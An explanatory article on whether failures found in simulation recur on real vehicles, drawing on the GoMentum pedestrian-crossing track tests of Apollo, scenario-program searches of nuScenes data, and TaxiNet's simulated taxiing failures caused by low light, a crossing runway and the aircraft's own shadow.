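# Do failures and guarantees found in simulation hold on real vehicles? Physical tests of camera-based learned controllers

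## How a simulated failure is checked on a real vehicle

A learned vision controller steers a vehicle with a neural network that turns each camera image into either a steering command or an estimate of the vehicle's position, from which ordinary control code computes the steering. Engineers have put such controllers on full-size cars, taxiing aircraft and small indoor cars, and they rely heavily on simulation to test them. One reason, according to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, is that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show with statistical confidence that an automated car has a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers.

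A simulator can run the controller through thousands of drives and identify the ones in which the vehicle left its lane. A real vehicle may behave differently under matching conditions, and engineers call that difference the sim-to-real gap, or reality gap. They measure it by repeating particular simulated drives with a real camera on real ground.

### One control cycle

In a car that follows the centreline of a lane, a camera records the road as an array of pixels. The network receives this image, x, and returns a command, u. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026), which tests a small camera-guided rover, uses the notation u = f(x) for this step. Motors carry out the command after a short delay and with some error. The car moves, and the camera takes its next image from a slightly different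 place. Each command therefore affects the next image, so engineers call this a closed loop.

Larger systems divide the network's job into separate steps. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual chain, in which sensing collects data, perception finds the lane and obstacles, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. An end-to-end system combines perception, planning and control in one network.

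A simulator replaces most of this loop. A rendering program draws the road from stored shapes and textures, a camera model stands in for the lens and sensor, and a physics engine stands in for the motors, the tyres and the ground. The delays become software settings. The network is the part most likely to stay the same, but it can change too. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, reports one participant's warning that a network may behave differently after engineers convert and optimise it for the vehicle's computer.

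*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) distinguishes the perception gap, which comes from differences between simulated and real sensor data, from the actuation gap, which comes from differences in how the vehicle responds to commands. The two quickly mix in a running vehicle, because a slightly wrong turn changes the camera image, which then changes the next steering command.

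The loop is also why engineers test at two levels. Model-level testing checks the network's outputs on individual images against known correct answers. System-level testing lets the network drive and checks what the vehicle does. Good results at the model level do not guarantee good driving. An average error of one degree might look excellent on test images, but at 10 metres per second, a heading error of one degree carries a car sideways by about 17 centimetres every second. If the error is always in the same direction and the network does not correct it from later images, the car is 1.5 metres off its line in under nine seconds. Sohail and colleagues also point out that a large error on one image need not make the vehicle fail.

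### From a safety requirement to a counterexample

Suppose the car must stay within 1.5 m of the centreline for a 20-second drive. The cross-track error, e(t), is the car's sideways distance from the line at time t, so the requirement is |e(t)| ≤ 1.5 for every t from 0 to 20. Engineers often write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time.

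The language comes with a score, the robustness value ρ. For this requirement,

ρ = 1.5 − (the largest |e(t)| during the 20 seconds).

If the car strays at most 1.1 m, ρ is +0.4 and the run passes, but if it strays 1.7 m, even for an instant, ρ is −0.2 and the run fails. Only what happens during the stated period affects ρ. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. A run that peaks at 119.6 within that time has a ρ of about 0.4, although the car passes 120 shortly afterwards.

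Falsification is an automated search for a run with a negative ρ. For a camera-guided car, the search might vary the height of the sun, the cloud cover and the car's starting position and heading. The program picks values, simulates the drive, computes ρ and uses the result to pick new values that might lower it. Small changes in the inputs can make ρ jump or change slope abruptly, so most tools use search methods that need no derivatives. A run with a negative ρ violates the requirement and, together with its recorded parameters, is called a simulated counterexample. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) was an early application of the idea to systems that contain a neural network. It examined whether a network's mistakes can make the whole system fail, using a model of an emergency-braking system as an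 example.

The size of ρ matters when a run moves from the simulator to the road. Suppose the real and simulated cross-track errors are known never to differ by more than 0.3 m at any moment of a matching run. Then a simulated run with ρ = +0.4 must also pass on the road, but one with ρ = −0.2 could pass or fail. A search that stops at the first negative ρ can easily return such a marginal run. The 0.3 m bound can only come from physical measurement.

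### What a physical test can settle

To check whether a simulated failure recurs on a real vehicle, a tester recreates on a track the conditions that caused it in simulation and lets the vehicle drive. If the vehicle passes, the simulated failure was spurious, and engineers who tried to repair it would have been working on a problem caused by a flaw in the simulator.

A missed failure occurs when the simulated vehicle passes a test and the real one does not. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the result false confidence. Missed failures are harder to find than simulated failures that don't occur on the real vehicle. Falsification produces a short list of failures to try, but there may be thousands of simulated successes, and checking them takes track time on drives that look safe.

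A proof about a simulated car applies to a real car only as far as its assumptions about images and motion hold there. Similarly, a statistical bound from simulated drives describes the simulator's failure rate, which may differ from the real vehicle's. If 10 of 10,000 independent simulated drives fail, the simulator's failure rate is about 0.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. More simulated drives would narrow that interval but would not move it closer to the vehicle's rate. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of learning methods for robots, describes using a small number of paired real and simulated trials to estimate the simulator's bias, then using that estimate to correct the results from the large simulated sample.

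### Four test settings

Engineers can move from a fully simulated drive to a fully physical one by replacing simulated parts with real ones a few at a time. The 2025 study by Lambertenghi and colleagues compared four settings on one small car.

| Setting | What the sensors supply | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated data | A simulated vehicle |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated data, generated for the real vehicle's position | The real vehicle |
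| Mixed reality | Real data with virtual objects inserted | The real vehicle |
| Fully physical | Real data | The real vehicle |

In the vehicle-in-the-loop setting, motion-capture cameras around the track measure the car's position. The simulator moves its own copy of the car to the same position and renders the view from there. The network computes a command from that view, and the real car carries it out. In mixed reality, the simulator renders only some objects, such as an obstacle, and software overlays them on the live camera image.

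The intermediate settings help locate the cause of a failure. If the failure appears with simulated motion but disappears when the real car moves, the motion model is the likely cause. If it persists with the real car but disappears when real camera images replace the rendered ones, the rendered images are the likely cause.

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) uses "hardware-in-the-loop" to mean a physical car on a physical track, while the 2026 mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues uses it to mean hardware, such as a control unit, that receives simulated inputs. Because such labels vary, the mapping records separately whether the scenario, the other road users, the sensing, the localisation, the actuation and the control computer are real.

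### The four possible outcomes of a matched pair

If the same 100 tests are run once in simulation and once on the vehicle, each test falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it passed or failed in each setting. The numbers here are invented.

| | Vehicle fails | Vehicle passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation fails | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Simulation passes | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

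The simulated and physical verdicts agree in 82 of the 100 pairs, but in 70 of those no failure occurred in either test. Of the 20 simulated failures, 8 did not occur on the vehicle, and the simulation missed 10 of the 22 physical failures. A simulator in which the car never failed would be useless for finding failures, yet it would still agree with the vehicle in 78 pairs.

An engineer therefore learns very little from an agreement rate alone, or from the share of simulated failures that recur. A study that takes only simulated counterexamples to the track fills in only the top row, so it cannot find failures that the simulation missed. Merging cells also causes problems. Stocco and colleagues counted a match whenever a test had the same severity score in simulation and in the physical run, which groups tests that passed in both with tests that failed equally badly in both.

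Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks of paired runs that report the full table. They found 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, but only 61 of them used metrics from more than one of four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Beyond driving, *SimVerity* (2026) studies when an agent's success in simulation carries over to physical deployment. It measures agreement on pass or fail, and cites a test-track comparison of individual driving scenarios as the closest precedent.

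Sohail and colleagues report all four combinations of simulated and real outcomes. They added 60 patterns of small noise patches to the rover's camera image and recorded whether the rover left its track. They tested each pattern twice in simulation and once on the real rover, which gave 120 comparisons: 58 in which both failed, 3 in which only the simulation failed, 28 in which only the real rover failed and 31 in which neither did. Simulated failures almost always recurred on the real rover (58 of 61), but simulated passes were unreliable, since the real rover failed in 28 of those 59 comparisons.

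These figures also depend on how the researchers chose the tests. They took 30 patterns that had failed in simulation and 30 that had not, and 67% of the patterns that failed physically had also failed in simulation. If 70% of the tested patterns had failed in simulation, the median share across their searches, the same physical failure rates within each group would have given about 82%.

Safety can also influence which conditions are tested on a real vehicle. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), whose controller is not camera-based, used simulation to find the conditions in which a real car could attempt a J-turn at the lowest risk, and took its measurements there. This is sensible for a car that might roll over, but it makes the most dangerous simulated runs the least likely to be checked physically.

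### What a fair replay holds fixed

A comparison measures the sim-to-real gap only if little else changes between the simulated and real runs. The network should have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, in both. Stocco and colleagues trained one network on simulator data and another on data from the real car, so differences in their results may come partly from the networks. The vehicle should also start from the same position, heading and speed. If the recorded parameters include the sun and clouds, the tester may have to wait for matching weather.

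The requirement should be the same in simulation and on the vehicle, and it should be measured the same way. In the rover study, a simulated run failed when the rover's centre strayed too far from the centreline. A physical run failed when both front wheels had crossed the line and the camera could no longer see it. The simulated track was a large oval, while the physical track was a U shape with tighter turns. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes to see whether the results carried over, and they suggest sensor noise, friction and lighting among the possible causes of the 28 missed failures. The tighter turns are at least as plausible a cause, and the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the other causes.

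At 10 metres per second, a car travels another metre for every extra tenth of a second between image and steering. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) therefore ran the driving software on the same workstation in all four settings to keep its delay comparable. To examine actuation alone, they recorded the commands sent to the real car and replayed them to the simulated one with the original timestamps. This replay leaves out the network, so it shows how the two vehicles respond to the same commands but not whether the controller would have recovered. When the network is driving, the two runs diverge after the first small difference, so the tester has to compare paths and pass/fail results instead of individual images.

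Even a careful replay will not give the same physical result every time. Stocco and colleagues list battery voltage, floor friction, sudden changes in light and the delay between prediction and movement as causes. They recharged their car whenever the battery fell below 11.8 volts, because it drove poorly at lower voltages. Sohail and colleagues recharged below 12 volts, then required two clean laps before resuming the tests.

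The results of repeated physical runs can still vary. In one scenario of the 2025 four-setting study, a small car that detected obstacles by LiDAR (laser ranging) instead of a camera failed in 4 of 8 physical runs. If the true chance of failure is one half, a single physical run has an even chance of showing no failure, which would make a genuine failure look spurious, and five runs still have a 3% chance of showing none. Even if a simulator reproduced the one-half chance exactly, a single simulated run and a single physical run would disagree half the time. The rover drove each noise pattern only once, so some of its 3 spurious and 28 missed failures may be due to chance.

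## A pedestrian crossing taken from simulator to test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, carried out such a replay with a full-size car. The car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses in front of it, stops partway and then walks on. The team, from the University of California, the motoring club AAA and LG Electronics, simulated this encounter more than a thousand times and repeated seven of the simulations on a test track. They wanted to know whether the unsafe cases would still be unsafe on the track and the safe ones still safe, and how closely the real car's path would follow the simulated one.

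The test car, a 2018 Lincoln MKZ, ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The car had three cameras, but Apollo detected obstacles by applying neural networks to LiDAR data. The results are therefore evidence about whether simulated failures recur on a real car, but not about failures that start in a camera image.

### Building the simulated crossing

The track was GoMentum Station in Concord, California, a test site with 19 miles of roads. The team made a digital twin, a simulated copy, of one of the site's urban areas. They drove through it collecting laser scans, position data and tens of thousands of photographs. They turned the scans into a 3D surface that included the bumps and cracks in the road, and covered it with textures made from the photographs. They then marked the lanes, crosswalks, signs and speed limits in LGSVL, LG's driving simulator.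 The simulated car and the real one used the same detailed road maps, which removed one possible source of disagreement between the simulation and the track tests.

The team described the encounter in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language for scenes such as traffic. A Scenic program gives each uncertain quantity a range or a distribution, and each execution draws one concrete scene. Here the car and the pedestrian always started from the same places, and the pedestrian walked in a straight line at 1 metre per second. Three quantities varied, each uniformly within its range:

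- the delay before the pedestrian started walking, from 7 to 15 seconds
- the distance walked before the pause, from 4 to 7 metres
- the length of the pause, from 1 to 3 seconds

The safety requirement was that the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian stay more than 2.5 metres apart. In metric temporal logic, a close relative of signal temporal logic, this is G(dist > 2.5), where G means "at every moment". The robustness value is then

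ρ = (the smallest distance during the run) − 2.5.

The threshold allows for the size of the car, whose centre is 2.1 metres from the front bumper and 0.95 metres from each side.

The VerifAI toolkit ran the falsification, drawing values from the Scenic program and storing passes and failures in separate tables. *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the toolkit's search methods, some of which spread tests over the whole range of parameters while others use earlier results to move towards failures. For the crossing, Fremont and colleagues simply sampled from the three ranges. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% (about 26) violated the requirement. The failures followed no simple pattern in the parameters, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed them.

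When the team plotted ρ against start delay and walking distance, they saw one main cluster of failures, plus others at long start delays. They left out the long delays because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. From the rest, they chose two failures (F1 and F2), three passes with parameters close to those of failures (M1 to M3), and two passes surrounded by other passes (S1 and S2).

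### Twenty-three runs

On the track, a motorised platform pulled an articulated dummy across the road. About eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and calibrate the equipment, and another half day for around 25 runs. This limited each case to between two and five runs.

| Case | Start delay (s) | Walk before pause (m) | Pause (s) | Smallest distance, simulated (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
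|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 10.54 | 4.50 | 2.67 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 11.53 | 4.24 | 2.93 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 8.50 | 4.23 | 2.13 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 8.77 | 5.02 | 1.96 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 9.97 | 4.92 | 1.03 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 7.64 | 6.88 | 2.85 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
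| S2 | 8.39 | 6.33 | 2.50 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

The two test cases predicted to fail were unsafe in 5 of their 8 track runs (62.5%), and in one of these the car hit the dummy. The five test cases predicted to pass were safe in 14 of their 15 runs (93.3%). The exact 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 24% to 91% for the first figure and 68% to 99.8% for the second.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 23 runs as independent. Runs of the same case share their parameters, so the eight "failure" runs repeat only two simulated failures. The evidence is weaker when counted by case. Three of the seven cases produced at least one unsafe run, including both predicted failures. If the simulator's predictions had been worthless and any three of the seven cases had been equally likely to go wrong, both predicted failures would still have been among the three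 one time in seven.

The 93.3% is also weak evidence that the simulator misses few failures. In simulation, 98% of cases passed. If one in fifteen of those failed on the track, 1,000 crossings drawn at random from the program would include about 65 physical failures that the simulator missed and only about 13 that it predicted, so it would miss five out of every six. The true share missed is probably lower, since ten of the fifteen "safe" runs came from cases that the team had picked for their closeness to failures. But with only one missed failure observed, the plausible rate of track failures among simulated passes runs from 0.2% to 32%, which is too wide a range to show how many physical failures the simulator would catch.

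The experiment supports using simulation to choose track tests. A tester who picked simulated cases at random to drive on the track would have spent nearly all of the day on cases that had passed in simulation. Through the search, the team found two cases that together produced five unsafe runs in eight attempts.

### How much one case varied

In the simulation of M3, the car and the pedestrian never came closer than 5.85 metres. One track run brought them within 1.94 metres, while the other two stayed close to the simulated value. The 1.94-metre run also had the shortest time to collision (the distance between car and pedestrian divided by the speed at which they are approaching) of all 23 runs, at 0.75 seconds. S1, which the team had classed as robustly safe, came within 0.29 metres of violating the requirement in one of its runs.

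M3's simulated ρ was 3.35, higher than S1's 2.95, so ranking the cases by ρ would have put M3 among the safer ones. The team classed M3 as marginal because of where its parameters lay, and that turned out to be the better warning. ρ describes a single simulated run, whereas failures at nearby parameter values suggest that a small change in timing could alter the outcome.

In the bad M3 run, the smallest distance was 3.91 metres less than in simulation. A simulated pass would need a safety margin ρ above 3.91 to rule out failure with an error that large, and none of the seven cases reached that.

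Distance was measured between the centres of the car and the pedestrian, so it does not reliably show whether they touched. A car is much longer than it is wide, so 2 metres between centres can mean contact at the front bumper or a gap at the side. The collision happened in a run with a smallest distance of 2.06 metres, but another run reached 1.58 metres without contact. Fremont and colleagues planned to measure between the surfaces of the car and the pedestrian in future.

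Some of the variation came from starting the dummy by hand. The team first wanted it to start when the car reached a set distance, but the platform did not support this, and starting it by hand at an estimated distance was inaccurate. They switched to a time delay, which the platform could not trigger automatically either, so an operator started a countdown when the car began to move and started the dummy by hand when the countdown ended. If a car is turning at 5 metres per second, an error of half a second moves the encounter by 2.5 metres, which is as much as the safety threshold.

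### Simulating the track runs again

To separate such errors from faults in the simulator, the team used recordings of several track runs to measure what the dummy had actually done. They entered these values into the simulator and ran each case five times with identical settings. A perfect simulator would now have reproduced the track run.

The simulated and real cars' paths overlapped for much of their length, but the simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model the slight uphill slope. The simulated car also started from a slightly different position, because Apollo would not drive from the real car's starting point.

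Five runs of the same simulation also differed from one another. The LGSVL simulator is deterministic, so Fremont and colleagues attribute the variation to Apollo or to its connection with the simulator, which carried data without a fixed schedule. They suggest running a simulated case several times before taking it to the track. If the results agree, the case is more likely to be reproducible on the track, but if they vary widely, the driving system may be too sensitive to small changes.

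They measured the differences with two distances between trajectories. The Skorokhod distance looks for the worst moment, after allowing one run's clock to speed up or slow down. If x(t) and y(t) are the two cars' positions and r is a retiming that never runs backwards, then

d(x, y) = the smallest achievable value, over all r, of max( largest |r(t) − t| , largest ‖x(t) − y(r(t))‖ ).

The first term is the largest clock shift in seconds, and the second is the largest remaining gap in metres. Two runs have a distance of 1 if they differ only by a gap of 1 metre at a single point, or only because one is a second late throughout.

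Dynamic time warping also matches the points of two trajectories in order, but it averages the gaps along the best match. A 1-metre gap gives a value near 0 if it occurs at only one point out of many, and 1 if it occurs at every point.

| Track run | Skorokhod, real to simulated | Skorokhod, between simulations | Time warping, real to simulated | Time warping, between simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
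| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| F1, run 1 (collision) | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

The team logged accurate positions for only these four runs. The case they call S3 is not among the seven they selected. Each figure is an average over the five simulations.

The real and simulated cars were about a metre apart on average by the time-warping measure. The Skorokhod values are five to ten times larger, so the disagreement was concentrated in parts of the drive. For S1, any retiming that shifts the clock by less than about 5.85 seconds still leaves the cars at least that many metres apart at some moment. The collision was the worst match of the four runs, and it was the one for which an accurate simulation would have been most useful. The simulator now had the dummy's measured timing, so the operator's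 errors can't explain much of the mismatch.

A proof about the simulated car could carry over to the real one if the bound on the Skorokhod distance were small enough. Fremont and colleagues concluded that distances of 5 to 11 were too large for this, given a safety threshold of 2.5 metres and roads about 6 metres wide. They reported only trajectories for the repeated simulations, so it is unclear whether the simulated car also hit the pedestrian when it had the measured timing.

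### What went wrong in the six unsafe runs

The team replayed the track recordings in Dreamview, a program that displays what Apollo has detected, what it expects other road users to do and what it plans to do itself. From this they proposed a cause for each of the six violations:

- In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The car had braked at first, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood still, and finally hit it.
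- In one run of F2, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, which made moving forward look safe.
- In the other four, including the M3 run, Apollo kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going first.

These are hypotheses from replayed data, and nobody tested them by correcting the suspected fault and driving again. They also cover only the track runs. On the track, F1 failed once because of a missed detection and once because of bad planning. It also failed in simulation, but that failure could have had either cause or a different one. Fixing the fault behind the simulated failure might therefore not have prevented the failures on the track.

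Only one of the six violations began with perception. Most of the failures that recurred on the track came from indecision in the planning software, which works from a list of detected objects instead of raw sensor data. Such failures may well transfer more easily than ones that depend on how a rendered pedestrian looks to a camera, so the 62.5% figure is a poor guide to how often camera failures would recur.

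### Searching recorded data for the failing scene

Testing seven cases took eight people and a day of track time, and some of the same researchers looked for a less demanding check. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) propose searching an existing collection of real sensor data for scenes like the one in which the network failed in simulation. Engineers can then run the network on those recordings to see whether it fails there too.

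Searching for real images like the failing scenario requires an exact definition of "like". For example, the scenario might be a Scenic program with a car on the road, a second car 4 to 10 metres ahead of it, and a rule that the second car is not in an intersection. Each real image has a label giving the position, heading and type of each object. The label matches the program if each object in the program can be paired with its own object in the label so that the program could have generated the labelled values, however unlikely they are. A photograph of a car 7 metres ahead matches, but one of a car 12 metres ahead does not. Extra objects, such as a pedestrian on the pavement, do not affect the match.

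The algorithm first tentatively assigns a labelled object to each role in the program. It then turns the program into logical constraints and checks them one at a time, each after the ones it depends on. In the example, it first checks whether the first car's labelled position is on a road. If so, it fixes that position and checks whether the car's heading is possible there. It then checks the second car's position and heading, and finally the rule about intersections. If a check fails, it tries another assignment. Apart from errors in the constraint solver, it returns a match exactly when one exists.

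Kim and colleagues tested the search with five scenarios on 700 Boston street images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Three people searched the same images by hand, and the researchers kept only the 49 matches on which all three agreed. The algorithm found those 49 and 20 more. Twelve of the extra matches were real ones that the people had missed, and the other eight came from errors in the dataset's labels, such as a pedestrian labelled as standing in an intersection who was on the pavement beside it.

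Each query took between 7 and 40 minutes, so the five together needed at least 68 minutes of computing. A person needed about an hour for all five. At this scale, the gain was more in accuracy and reduced human labour than in speed.

The search found only 2 images of a car driving against the traffic with another vehicle close by, and none of a car cutting in from the right. Falsification is good at producing unusual and dangerous scenes, which ordinary driving data rarely contain. When the search finds no images, engineers know what to record next, but the simulated failure remains unchecked.

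A further difficulty for camera-based controllers is that the search compares only features that appear in both the program and the labels. The nuScenes labels that Kim and colleagues used gave only position, heading and type. If a simulated failure depended on a low sun or a wet road, the search would return scenes with the right arrangement of cars in any light or weather. A network could do well on those images without facing the condition that made it fail in simulation. Labels can include weather and time of day, but someone has to record them.

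### From single images to video

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the search from static scenes to behaviour over time, which is needed to represent a pedestrian who hesitates. Its labels give each object's position at every time step and what it is doing, such as following its lane, changing lane or standing still.

In the main example, a car follows its lane and changes lane when it comes within some distance of a stopped car, with the distance drawn from a range of 1 to 15 metres. At 20 metres the program allows only lane following, so a video of a car changing lane there does not match. At 10 metres it allows either behaviour, because the drawn threshold could be above or below 10. The algorithm tracks every behaviour the program still allows at each step and discards those that are inconsistent with the recording.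 The video matches if at least one behaviour remains for every object throughout a stretch of a chosen length.

The researchers chose four scenarios and five nuScenes videos for each. The algorithm classified 16 of the 20 videos correctly, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5, two general-purpose AI models from 2024 that newer ones have since replaced. The comparison was uneven because the algorithm worked from labels, while the models had to interpret the video and identify the objects in it. The algorithm's errors again came from the labels. A separate network had estimated what each vehicle was doing, and in one video its label changed from a left turn to a right turn midway through a clear left turn.

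Computing time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the recording but exponentially with the number of objects. With eight objects, there are up to 40,320 ways to pair them, and the search exceeded its 10-second limit.

Both papers test only the search. The method is meant to show whether a simulated failure persists in the matching images, but neither paper runs a perception network on them to find out.

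Even a complete version would be a model-level test, because a fixed recording leaves out the closed loop, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out. At GoMentum, a recording could have exposed the missed detection behind the collision, since engineers could check whether the network finds the pedestrian in each frame. The four planning failures would be much harder to reproduce, because the car's creep forward changed the situation and the software then revised its decision, whereas in a recording the car moves the same way whatever the software decides.

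### Replays since 2020

In later work with the same tools, Viswanadha and colleagues tested the newer Apollo 6.0 in ten simulated scenarios, with between 51 and 76 simulations for each search method, and found violations in nine of the scenarios. They did not test any of these on a real car. At least one of their requirements could be violated for reasons unrelated to driving. The car had to move at least 11 metres, partly to check that Apollo was communicating with the simulator, which it did not always do.

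Camera-based counterparts to GoMentum appear to be rare in the 2026 mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues, which covers peer-reviewed studies found through a database search in May 2026. Of its 235 studies, 56 concern camera perception, and 8 of those used a full-size vehicle. The mapping records no safety outcome, such as a collision rate, a time to collision or a pass/fail rate, for any of the 8. The count could miss a relevant replay, because the mapping files some work on whole driving systems, including GoMentum, under other headings. But most of the camera studies in the mapping compare images or detections, and the closed-loop evidence on camera-guided steering comes largely from smaller vehicles, such as the rover that Sohail and colleagues tested with noise patches.

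## Camera-guided aircraft taxiing in simulation and on a real runway

TaxiNet is an experimental system that uses camera images to keep a full-size aircraft on the centreline of a runway. Boeing developed it for the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Researchers have found well over a thousand failures of TaxiNet in simulation and traced several kinds to particular features of the images. Boeing has also made a real aircraft of the type used in the simulations taxi automatically, but no published experiment compares the simulated failures with the real aircraft's behaviour.

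### From the wing camera to the nose wheel

A camera on the aircraft's right wing faces forward. TaxiNet's network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline. A hand-written controller computes a steering angle from these estimates. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a version of the network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters, which takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels.

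*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives equations for a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine propeller aircraft, taxiing at v = 5 metres per second. If p is the cross-track error, θ the heading error and φ the steering angle, each time step Δt changes the aircraft's position and heading by

p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where L is the distance between the front and rear wheels. The steering law is

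φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

with p in metres and the angles in degrees. An aircraft that is parallel to the centreline but 2 metres to one side of it therefore steers back at about 1.5 degrees.

These equations show how large an error in the network's estimates the aircraft can tolerate. The steering settles at zero when the estimated position and heading errors cancel out, wherever the aircraft actually is. If the estimate of p is always 2 metres too high, the aircraft settles 2 metres off the line. A constant error in the heading estimate shifts it sideways by about 0.6 metres per degree, so an error of just over 2.5 degrees moves it 1.5 metres.

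### Four thousand runs in a flight simulator

Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for violations with Scenic and VerifAI, the tools used in the pedestrian tests. X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, generated the camera images and simulated the aircraft's motion. Boeing gave its partners at the University of California a trained network without telling them which images it had been trained on, so they did not know in advance where it might be weak. They later learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments, which produced the published numbers.

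The search varied six parameters:

- the starting distance along the runway, up to 2,000 metres
- the starting distance from the centreline, up to 8 metres on either side
- the starting heading, up to 30 degrees off the runway's direction
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- the cloud type, from six options between clear and stormy
- the amount of rain

Since many runs started outside the 1.5-metre limit, the team gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within it. The aircraft then had to stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. The robustness value ρ therefore depended only on the largest cross-track error between 10 and 30 seconds.

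The team simulated more than 4,000 runs with randomly chosen parameters. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of them, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them.

With this many runs, the 55.2% figure is accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points for the simulated test conditions. It does not estimate how often TaxiNet would succeed at an airport, where few aircraft would start tracking the centreline from 8 metres away and 30 degrees off course.

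### Low light, a crossing runway and a shadow

To find out why TaxiNet failed, the team plotted ρ against each parameter. TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning. At 8 am it did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, which is consistent with dim light causing the failures.

Performance was similar along most of the runway but was much worse when the aircraft started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres from the beginning. For those starts, ρ fell to around −30, which means that the aircraft strayed more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map showed another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, where the centreline and edge markings were obscured in the simulated images.

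The afternoon failures were harder to explain. At 2 pm TaxiNet did worse under a clear sky than under dark cloud, although it did very well at noon, when the light was brightest. In the images, the team saw that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

To test whether the shadow was responsible, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, kept the sky clear and varied only the time of day. They did this once with normal rendering and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane. The strong afternoon fluctuations in ρ seen with normal rendering disappeared when shadows were off. The team had much weaker evidence for the other two causes, which they inferred from the plots, the map and the images without a similar experiment.

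Fremont and colleagues also checked whether the steering controller was at fault by repeating the failed runs with the simulator's true cross-track and heading errors in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so they attributed all the failures to the network's mistakes. In the pedestrian tests, by contrast, planning caused most of the unsafe runs on the track.

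The controller could steer the simulated aircraft when it had correct information, but a different design might have handled incorrect information better. For example, averaging the inputs over several seconds might have reduced the effect of brief errors. The test also relied on X-Plane's model of the aircraft's motion, so it did not show whether the same steering law would work with a real Caravan's tyres and brakes, or in a crosswind.

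### Retraining in the same simulator

The team next trained new networks on images from X-Plane, using as many images as for the original network but collecting them under different conditions.

| Network | Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's training conditions | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Random samples from the search conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
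| Halton | Samples spread evenly over the search conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised | Extra samples from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The retrained generic network performed consistently throughout the day and under each cloud type, so the failures linked to low light and shadows had largely disappeared. At the crossing, however, even the specialised network still usually let the aircraft drift several metres from the line, although it rarely left the runway.

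These improvements are also simulation results. The new training images came from the same simulator as the test runs and, for the generic and Halton networks, from the same range of conditions. A network that learns to handle X-Plane's shadows may still make mistakes with real ones. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019), which reports on a separately trained TaxiNet, explains that images are collected in X-Plane because operating a real aircraft is expensive.

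The specialised network did worse than the generic and Halton networks on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the team continued training the generic network with 20% more images, all from around the crossing. Its success rate fell from 82% to 73%, whereas adding the same number of general images raised it to 85%. If the failure at the crossing were spurious, an engineer who retrained the network to fix it could make the real aircraft less safe elsewhere on the runway.

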